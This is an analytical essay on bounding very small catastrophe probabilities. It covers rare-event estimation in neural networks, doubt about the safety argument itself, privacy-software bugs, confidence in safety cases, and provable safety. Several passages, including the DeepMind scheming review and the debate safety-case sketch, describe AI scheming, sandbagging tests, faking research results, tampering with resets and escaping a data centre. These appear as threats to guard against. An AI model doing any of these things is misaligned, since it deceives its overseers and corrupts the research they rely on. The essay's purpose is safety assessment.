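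The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers changed the network so that its average output became the probability that an internal value exceeded 3. They gave the method about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Random sampling with that many inputs would be useless for probabilities much below 2 × 10⁻⁴. The method's typical error stayed under 30% at probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, and it beat every alternative the researchers tried down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

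Training is the main obstacle. In a random network, the activations stay close to bell curves, so a few cumulants describe them well. Training creates patterns that depart from bell curves in ways the method does not track, as the center explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Depth is also a problem, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. In 2026 the center and AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions, opened a contest to improve on these results. The contest also starts with random networks, because trained ones are "remarkably hard".

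*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the center's researchers, describes how the method might eventually work on trained models. The researchers would watch the training process, record each new pattern as it formed and pass this record to the estimator. They think they need to watch because the patterns in a finished network could be too hard to find, like the undetectable backdoors described earlier. According to the article, the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step. The plan also needs a precise definition of catastrophe and a way to handle real users' queries, which follow no known formula.

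In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director estimates a chance of about 10% that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. Those goals include finding efficient explanations of trained models and answering questions that sampling cannot settle. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

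### Estimates and upper limits

The table compares the methods by the smallest probabilities at which researchers have checked them.

| Method | Smallest probability checked | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting clean tests | About 3/N | Any | Upper limit with stated confidence |
| Extreme-value forecast | The riskiest of 90,000 queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Estimate |
| Importance sampling with an unsafe version | About 10⁻⁴ | 14 billion parameters | Estimate |
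| Multilevel splitting and logit decomposition | 10⁻⁹ | Four layers | Estimate |
| Cumulants from the weights | About 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Four hidden layers, untrained | Estimate |

Researchers have checked estimates of probabilities as small as one in a billion only in models far too small to be dangerous. For models people use, they have checked estimates only down to probabilities many orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹⁴. The oldest method, counting failures, is the only one that gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit holds for the population of queries that the testers sampled.

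Importance sampling could also give a limit in principle. Suppose a developer could show that no harmful answer is more than W times as likely under the original model as under the unsafe version. If k samples from the unsafe version contained no harmful answer, the rule of three would limit its risk to 3/k, and the original model's risk would be at most 3W/k. With W at one in a million, 30,000 clean samples would support a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ for the query tested. Quantilizers provide the same kind of multiplicative bound. However, a tester can calculate the ratio of the two probabilities only for answers that appear in the sample, and would have to prove that it is at most W for all the harmful answers that do not.

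An estimate without a limit is a problem mainly because it may be too low, which could lead the developer to release a model that causes a catastrophe. Overestimating the risk leads instead to a delayed release or an unnecessary safeguard. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule reflects this difference by penalizing an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. When the estimates are off by a factor of a hundred, the penalty for the low one is 26 times as large.

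An estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low by the same factor also understates the average risk. If a method reports a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and the true value is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, the average of the two possible values is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the reported figure.

Choosing between models can make underestimation worse. Suppose a developer trains ten equally dangerous versions of an assistant and releases the one with the lowest estimated risk. If the errors are independent and typically about one order of magnitude, that estimate will be too low by a factor of about 35 on average. The developer can correct for chance errors by estimating the chosen version's risk again with fresh samples. Fresh samples will not help if the version had the lowest estimate because it fails in a way the method cannot detect. In that case, a second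 method that misses different kinds of failures would be a better check.

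## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ is the probability of failure if the calculation and everything it relies on are correct. It doesn't include the chance that the developer misunderstood how attackers behave, made an arithmetic mistake or ran faulty software. When the calculated figure is this small, such mistakes can account for nearly all of the real risk.

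### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

Pr[X] = Pr[X if A] × Pr[A] + Pr[X if not A] × Pr[not A]

A safety report gives only Pr[X if A], where X is a catastrophic failure and A means that the safety argument is sound. It omits Pr[not A], the probability that the reasoning, model or implementation behind that figure is wrong.

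Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵, so the total probability is about ten thousand times the reported figure. With the same chance of a flaw, a better calculation that lowered the reported figure to 10⁻¹² would leave the total at about 10⁻⁵, and so would a proof that the catastrophe is impossible.

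According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. The chance that physicists had overlooked something was surely much larger.

For a chatbot, the chance that the safety argument is wrong can by itself equal all the risk a developer is willing to accept. Suppose a developer argues that p, the chance of failure per query, is 10⁻¹⁴, which gives a 1% risk of at least one failure over a trillion queries a year. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and p is really 10⁻⁹, in which case there would be about a thousand failures a year, the total risk of at least one failure is about 2%. Lowering the claimed p to 10⁻¹⁸ would reduce the total only to about 1%, because the 1% chance of a flawed argument would remain,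 and a flaw would affect every query.

### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in other fields. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but under one statistical model the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. These figures make it look reasonable to assume a 1% chance that a complicated argument is wrong, though none of them comes from safety cases.

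Mistakes can occur in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the mistake was in the model. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of its creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. They reasoned partly from cosmic rays, which have long caused similar collisions in space without visible disasters. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Even if such collisions destroyed planets, anyone studying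 the question would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected analysis put the chance even lower, below 10⁻¹².

The original calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the whole calculation would have about a 0.3% chance of error, more than a million times the probability the physicists reported.

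### Objections to the formula

The most serious objection is that nobody knows what numbers to put in the formula. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values cannot be obtained, and that the probability of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest to estimate. If the probability that the argument is wrong is between 0.1% and 10%, and the probability of disaster in that case is between one in a million and one in ten, the second term could be anywhere from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻². The formula can show that a claim of 10⁻⁹ is unsupported, but it cannot give a reliable replacement.

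Ord and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to find what a defender of the LHC would have to believe. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the second term must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance that the argument is flawed were only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and whoever wants to go ahead has to give reasons for believing that it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, adds that rough expert judgements are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices.

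Allowing for mistakes in the argument nearly always raises a reported risk of 10⁻⁹, because that risk has almost no room to fall. Another objection, that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower, is fair for a reported risk of 30%.

Critics could also say that the exercise is hopeless because some doubt always remains. Independent arguments can reduce it, however. The LHC's main analysis of black holes gave three:

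- According to several physical theories, any black holes would evaporate at once.
- Black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case the ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage.
- Stable, uncharged black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

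The three share some physics, though, so like layered safeguards they are more likely to fail together than multiplying their separate doubts would suggest.

The formula also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Ord and colleagues calculate that if their method would raise a reported probability of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong should raise it to about 10⁻⁷.

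### Correct theorems and faulty software

Privacy research has clear examples of this problem, because researchers can check a program's behaviour against the theorem it is supposed to implement. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that all four publicly available general-purpose systems for private data analysis were vulnerable to the same attack, even though the standard theorem they relied on, that Laplace noise gives pure differential privacy, was correct.

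The fault lay in how computers store numbers. A program usually draws Laplace noise by picking a random number between 0 and 1, taking its logarithm and multiplying the result by the noise scale. In exact arithmetic, this makes any published figure possible whatever the true count. But a computer can represent only some numbers, and this procedure produces some of them too often and others never. The gaps fall in different places for different true counts, so a published figure may be possible if the true count is 100 but impossible if it is 101. Mironov compares this to adding noise that is always even. Anyone could then tell 100 from 101 by checking whether the published figure was even, however large the noise.

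At ε = 10⁻⁶, an attacker should learn almost nothing from an answer. In the usual implementation, however, an attacker could use nearly 40% of answers to rule out one of two neighbouring counts with certainty. Ruling out a count with certainty is an infinite privacy loss, and the probability of such a loss cannot exceed δ, so the software's true δ was at least about 0.4 rather than the zero stated in the theorem. Mironov used the flaw to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, on a total privacy budget below 10⁻⁶. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, later extended this kind of attack to Gaussian noise and to privately trained deep learning models.

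An audit can find such errors even when nobody knows their cause. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a published method for training image classifiers with a claimed privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled picture. They chose an error threshold using separate models, then guessed that a model had been trained on the extra picture if its error on that picture was below the threshold.

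The guess was "yes" for 4,922 of the models that had seen the picture and for 174 of those that had not, a ratio of about 28. The claimed guarantee allows a ratio of only about 1.2, since δ is negligible here. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79. If it were not, the probability of a result this strong would be less than one in ten billion. When calculating how much noise to add, the program had divided by the batch size of 4,096 one time too many, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and began correcting the software.

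A much smaller audit would have refuted the claim of 0.21 with 99% confidence, using a thousand models and about eight hours on one graphics processor. Tramèr and colleagues also knew of two very similar mistakes in other privacy software.

Later audits have found many more. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 privacy violations found in an audit of 12 open-source libraries. The audit tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers and compares what happens inside the program. In one library, the noise could shrink to zero under certain settings. Another used its privacy budget twice on the same column but counted it once. A third had a mistake that was not in the original research code. Developers apparently introduced it when they moved the code into a new package.

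Several libraries, including OpenDP and Google's, passed the tests. Cebere and colleagues warn that passing does not prove a library correct, because the tests cover only particular datasets and code paths. They add that random sampling may miss a failure that occurs only 0.01% of the time. An audit is therefore good at finding frequent errors but could easily miss the rare, total failure that critics of δ worry about.

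### What a pure guarantee is still worth

These errors strengthen Desfontaines's argument that a tiny δ adds little to the risk from faulty software. Suppose a hospital's privacy software has a 1% chance of containing a serious bug, and such a bug would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a given patient. Under a pure guarantee, the patient's risk is then 10⁻⁵ instead of zero. An approximate guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁶ and the same software risk raises it to at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the increase would be too small to matter.

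A defender of pure guarantees can reply that a correct proof still removes one source of failure, and that bugs are a reason to fix the software. Mironov did this for Laplace noise by rounding the published figure to a coarse grid after adding the noise. He proved that the program, even with its imperfect arithmetic, satisfies a pure guarantee. If the true answers lie within a thousand times the noise scale, the fix adds only about 2 × 10⁻¹² to ε. The proof still assumes that the computer rounds its results correctly.

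Pure guarantees can also be easier to check. An auditor can refute a pure guarantee by finding one output that is possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour. To refute an approximate guarantee, the auditor has to show that such outputs happen more often than δ allows, which could take millions of runs if δ is 10⁻⁶. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that auditing approximate guarantees may widen the gap between the privacy loss an audit can demonstrate and the true loss.

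These advantages depend on the pure algorithm being reasonably simple. If removing a δ of one in a million requires extra code with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of exposing everyone, the pure version is more dangerous. Mironov's first two repair ideas, rounding the noise before adding it and filling in its gaps, seemed sensible but failed. Formal verification, in which software checks a proof about the program, can eliminate whole classes of bugs. According to Cebere and colleagues, few developers use it for privacy, because it usually requires learning specialized programming languages.

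### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case for an AI system can go wrong in many more places than a program that adds noise to a count. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studies how to assign a probability to a top-level claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". If we could estimate this probability well, we could subtract it from one to get the argument doubt.

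The simplest methods combine an assessor's confidence in each supporting claim. If a case needs 100 independent claims and the assessor is 99% sure of each, multiplying gives 37% confidence that all are true. If the claims may depend on one another, the assessor can add up the doubts instead, as in the union bound. A hundred doubts of 1% add up to 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence that all the claims are true.

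More elaborate methods for quantifying confidence in a safety argument have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The usual evidence for a method was one worked example with a plausible result. For each method, they tried to construct an example that gave an implausible result, and they succeeded for nine. They concluded that the methods should be tested in controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

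In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a new method that they say avoids those counterexamples. They used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts, but found that both always gave very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignored the structure of the argument. For example, a second independent test of the same property should raise an assessor's confidence, but multiplication lowers it. The new method uses different formulas depending on how the supporting claims relate to each other. Assessors apply it only after they have checked the argument's logic and dealt with every known objection.

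The numbers could avoid known counterexamples and still be inaccurate. Testing their accuracy would require checking whether claims held with 99% confidence turn out to be true about 99% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the numbers as subjective judgements, useful mainly for finding weak points and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. They also mention that avoiding numbers can cause misunderstanding, as when officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

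A single probability can hide whether an assessor has conflicting evidence or none. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) splits confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With the usual settings, uncertainty is 2/(N + 2) after N pieces of evidence. An assessor with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, while one with 499 pieces for the claim and 499 against it has an uncertainty of 0.002, although both would give the claim a probability of 50%. The method also requires a separate opinion on each step from evidence to claim, where safety cases often have gaps. It cannot justify extreme confidence with little evidence, since reducing uncertainty to 10⁻⁹ would take about two billion pieces.

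Engineers cite the extra work as a reason not to use these methods. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three of them would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements. Diemert and Weber modelled these times, assuming that software fills in most of the settings and that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes on average. Five minutes is very little time to find a hidden flaw, and they did not study whether the confidence figures these methods produce are right.

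### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a more thorough review of a real AI safety case, which did not reach a numerical estimate. The case was Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The six reviewers, including Bloomfield, who developed the review method with Rushby, spent about four person-months on it.

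DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

The reviewers challenged the claim about stealth by citing two accidents that involved none. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike crash caused losses of about $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. These cases show that one change which passes ordinary checks can do enormous damage, but they do not show that a scheming model could do something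 similar.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers considered rating the strength of the evidence in numbers but used words instead, because the necessary probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

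Barrett and colleagues also listed many defeaters, which are specific doubts that could overturn a conclusion. DeepMind had identified some of these and still expected its argument to hold in the near future, but it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues concluded that with so many defeaters unresolved, nobody could assess the remaining risk or how much confidence the case deserved. There was therefore no basis for estimating Pr[not A] in the formula.

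The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged the safety case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, though it was unclear whether the company had done so. They also had little contact with DeepMind. The company may have answers to some of the objections in unpublished documents, but until outsiders can check those answers, they have to count the objections as part of their doubt about the argument.

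## Whether "with high probability" is enough

Suppose a developer has good evidence that its assistant will, with high probability, never cause a catastrophe. Whether this justifies releasing the assistant is partly an ethical question, since the people at risk include many who will never use it. The case for release needs three premises:

1. Over the whole period of use, the probability of a catastrophe is at most P.
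2. All the catastrophes in that period together would cause a loss of at most L.
3. An expected loss of P × L is acceptable, given the system's benefits and the alternatives to it.

### Why zero is too strict

The best support for this argument is that people already rely on similar arguments. An attacker could guess a 128-bit encryption key by luck, but even one who tried a trillion keys a second for a billion years would have only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of finding it. Banks reasonably treat that as safe.

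Aviation also depends on keeping small probabilities small. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2023) credits careful design, construction and maintenance for the rarity of building collapses, about one per million structure-years. Each inspection barely changes the chance of a disaster, but most people still admire a thorough inspector, or a pilot who practises for emergencies that will probably never happen.

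A rule that allowed no chance of catastrophe would forbid aircraft, dams and most medicines. Similarly, a court that required certainty of guilt would never convict anyone.

AI developers lack some of the advantages that make these practices reasonable in cryptography and aviation. A good encryption key is random and secret, so even a clever attacker can only guess it unless the cipher has a flaw, and each bit added to the key halves the chance that a guess is right. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people on board, and airlines can ground other planes of the same type while investigators look for the cause.

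### Testing the premises

The probability P has to cover every user, copy and year of use, as well as the chance that the safety argument is wrong. A low probability per query, or even per year, does not establish the premise, because the risk accumulates. A developer who allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year accepts about a 40% chance of at least one over 50 years.

Whether a low P is enough can also depend on the size of L. If P is one in ten thousand and a catastrophe would kill at most 10,000 people, the expected loss is at most one life. If it could kill all eight billion people, the expected loss could be as high as 800,000 lives. *A Small Chance of Disaster*, an essay on climate change by the philosopher John Broome, argues that an unlikely event can matter more than the likely outcome if it is bad enough, and gives human extinction as a possible example. Extinction might also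 prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later, and people disagree about how to count that loss. If L has no upper limit, an argument based on expected loss cannot show that any probability above zero is low enough.

Developers may also set L too low by considering only the accidents they can easily imagine. Suppose the probability of an accident with at least N deaths falls tenfold each time N grows tenfold. Each tenfold range of accident sizes, such as 100 to 1,000 deaths, then contributes equally to the expected number of deaths. A developer who left out accidents with more than 10,000 deaths would miss about 60% of the expected deaths.

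Whether P × L is acceptable depends on what else the developer could do. Suppose an assistant's medical advice would save 300 lives a year, but the assistant has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so releasing it looks better than doing nothing. Now suppose a version without detailed knowledge of pathogens would save 290 lives, with a one-in-a-million chance of the same epidemic. Its expected loss is one life. If the developer could release that version instead, the full version is hard to justify, even though its benefits exceed its expected harm.

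Expected loss also leaves out who bears the risk. A patient who takes a drug despite its side effects accepts a risk for their own benefit. Most victims of an epidemic would have had no say in the assistant's release, and some would have gained nothing from it.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The loss premise is easy to satisfy if no single mistake can do much harm. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

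Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the value of the overall outcome, let T be the number of decisions, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to get within about

ρ × k × √T

of the total value that a perfectly aligned system would achieve. Dividing by T gives an average shortfall of about ρk/√T per decision. If a bad decision costs at most a dollar and k is 1,000, the average shortfall over ten billion decisions is about one cent, ignoring constant factors.

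The shortfall per decision shrinks because the system learns from its mistakes. When users start asking new kinds of questions, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. The usual proof of this bound requires convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, though Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them in practice.

If one decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is as large as the catastrophe and the bound is useless. Retraining can't undo an irreversible mistake. Christiano therefore splits AI alignment into a low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. He started with the low-stakes problem because he did not yet know how to state the other one precisely.

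AI systems can cause harm even when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards make every large change slow, but AI systems still cause a gradual decline through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. In that world, a low measured error rate would be reassuring only if people could recognize the errors.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

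Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this restriction to make an average error rate sufficient. They imagine an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

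Developers train the agent through debate, in which one AI system argues for an answer and another challenges it. They continue this training while the agent is in use. The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit during use.
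4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. They argue that successful sabotage would still take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

For example, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and has an error rate of 0.1%, which means ten errors on average. If Z is 50 and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per run. If Z is 1, sabotage is almost certain. Whether an error rate is low enough therefore depends on how much harm a single action can do.

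A saboteur's errors would not be independent, though. By Markov's inequality, an average of ten errors per run guarantees only that at most 20% of runs contain 50 or more. Out of a thousand runs, 200 could have 50 errors each while the rest had none. The safety case needs a limit on the errors within each run as well as a low average. The runs must also be isolated from one another. Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model.

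The sketch covers sabotage through research papers but not malicious code or escape from the data centre, and it excludes questions that involve value judgements. Nobody yet knows how to stop debaters from deliberately avoiding good strategies during training, which would prevent training from reinforcing those strategies. Human judges may have consistent biases, and a paper could mislead its readers without containing a false statement. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

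In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims fail. An agent could behave well until it takes one decisive action, and retraining it afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes them, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem. They also hope people are better at spotting severe errors than minor ones, so that the remaining errors would do little harm. They think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. But a weaker system under tight restrictions might do the research needed to make later systems safe.

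Feakins and colleagues criticize alignment safety cases for justifying a system only after developers have built it. They want safety to come from decisions made throughout development. The debate sketch partly avoids their criticism because its first step is to design a setting where errors do limited harm.

### Proof or probability

If developers cannot lower the stakes, they could try to rule out failure. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call for mathematical proof that powerful AI systems meet requirements set by people, which resembles demanding a pure guarantee in privacy. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AI will very likely find and exploit the weakness, but that even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible".

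Tegmark and Omohundro propose that computer chips run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification. DNA synthesizers and drones would require similar proofs before acting. Checking a proof is reliable and takes little computation, so an untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof. They expect that the programs would generally be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the methods that this code carries out.

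They thought the two hardest steps would be writing such code and proving it correct, and AI systems have since become much better at both. People would still have to write the specification, which is fairly easy for some properties, such as preventing anyone from logging in without valid credentials. But an intruder could guess the credentials, and the proposed hardware would sometimes rely on cryptographic signatures, which someone could in principle forge by luck. Even this version of proof would therefore depend in places on claims that hold only with high probability.

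Tegmark has also made a weaker demand. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least", just as the law bans selling drugs without them.

He and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which allows guarantees that limit the probability of harm without reducing it to zero. Such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A verifier could qualify without a formal proof by calculating a limit on the probability of harm with a method that has a known rate of convergence.

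Critics doubt that either kind of guarantee can cover the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

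Dickson thinks biology is much harder still. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate it for years inside a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Scientists would also need precise data about the body's starting state. A Google project to map about a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

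Defenders reply that this is an objection to a stronger proposal than theirs. A DNA synthesizer doesn't need a simulation of the human body to refuse certain known pathogens, and engineers can design machines to be easy to verify. Defenders also point out that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson answers that limiting the chance of making a dangerous pathogen to 1% would be far less useful than guaranteeing that it never happens, especially when attackers are looking for weaknesses.

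Developers can prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, because that is a property of its software, but the proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks that formal models of biology are far beyond current science, and that verified software would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

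The dispute in AI safety differs from the one in privacy. A privacy theorem can cover every possible dataset and output, because both are information, but a theorem about AI safety covers only the world model. If that model leaves out the way a catastrophe would happen, a proof of zero risk is no more reliable than a proof that the risk is below 10⁻⁹.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues for probabilistic safety guarantees for robots and self-driving cars. It says that proving safety in every possible situation takes too much computation and makes systems overly cautious, and that, as far as the researchers know, nobody has proved that a self-driving car will never crash. It proposes instead to prove that the average failure rate is below a threshold, then keep lowering the threshold as the system improves.

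This approach suits cars, since most crashes do limited harm and engineers can learn from them. It is harder to apply to catastrophes. In the simplest version of He and colleagues' formula, every failure counts equally, although the general form allows some to count for more. The average also depends on how often each situation occurs. They account for hostile people by assuming the worst behaviour within reasonable limits, but they leave out hacking and other security attacks, which could be among the most likely routes to an AI catastrophe.

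### Small chances that affect many people

A probabilistic guarantee can leave a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that chances this small are often worth considering. In *Correspondence* (1981), he considered a US presidential election in which one vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding the result. With 200 million Americans, voting for the better candidate has positive expected value if that candidate's victory would benefit the average American more than half as much as voting burdens the voter.

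Parfit applied the same reasoning to accidents. It may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but most people would not say the same of a nuclear engineer who thinks about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths in the engineer's case is one, because the number of people at risk offsets the small chance.

Repetition has the same effect, as Parfit added in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). Suppose each of a reactor's components has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, the world could expect a catastrophe about every ten days. An engineer who ignored each chance because it was small would miss this combined risk. A developer who dismisses a one-in-a-million failure rate per query makes the same mistake,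 usually with far more repetitions.

### Ignoring risks below a threshold

The opposing view is the *de minimis* principle, which allows people to ignore risks below some threshold. The philosopher Martin Smith points out that people do this every day, for instance when they drive somewhere without considering the chance of a fatal crash.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also solves some theoretical puzzles. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet almost nobody would pay even $1,000 to play. If the player ignores results with a probability below one in a million, the game is worth just $19. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) notes that ignoring tiny chances also helps moral theories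 with absolute prohibitions. If a theory prohibits any chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids almost everything, because almost any act carries some such chance.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no way of setting the threshold for ignoring a risk works. A fixed number is arbitrary, because a risk of 1.00001 in a million is hardly different from a risk of one in a million. Another proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Suppose two chemicals each raise a person's chance of death by half a percentage point, one from 0% and the other from 10%. Investigators could identify the first chemical's victims, but they could not distinguish deaths caused by the second from random variation. The proposal would therefore ignore only the second chemical, even though both add the same risk.

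The right threshold also depends on how many people face the risk. Even a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death would mean 100 million deaths in an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people. Lundgren and Stefánsson therefore consider a threshold that varies with the context, and find that it leads to a dilemma.

For example, suppose a rule lets a town of 10,000 people ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death per person. Each town has about a 1% chance of a death. If a thousand such towns follow the rule, together they ignore an almost certain death. Ten deaths are expected among their ten million people, and the chance that nobody dies is about 0.005%.

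Dividing a catastrophe into separate possibilities creates a similar problem. A developer could list a thousand ways for an assistant to help with an attack and ignore every one because its probability is just below the threshold. If these are mutually exclusive, their combined probability is almost a thousand times the threshold.

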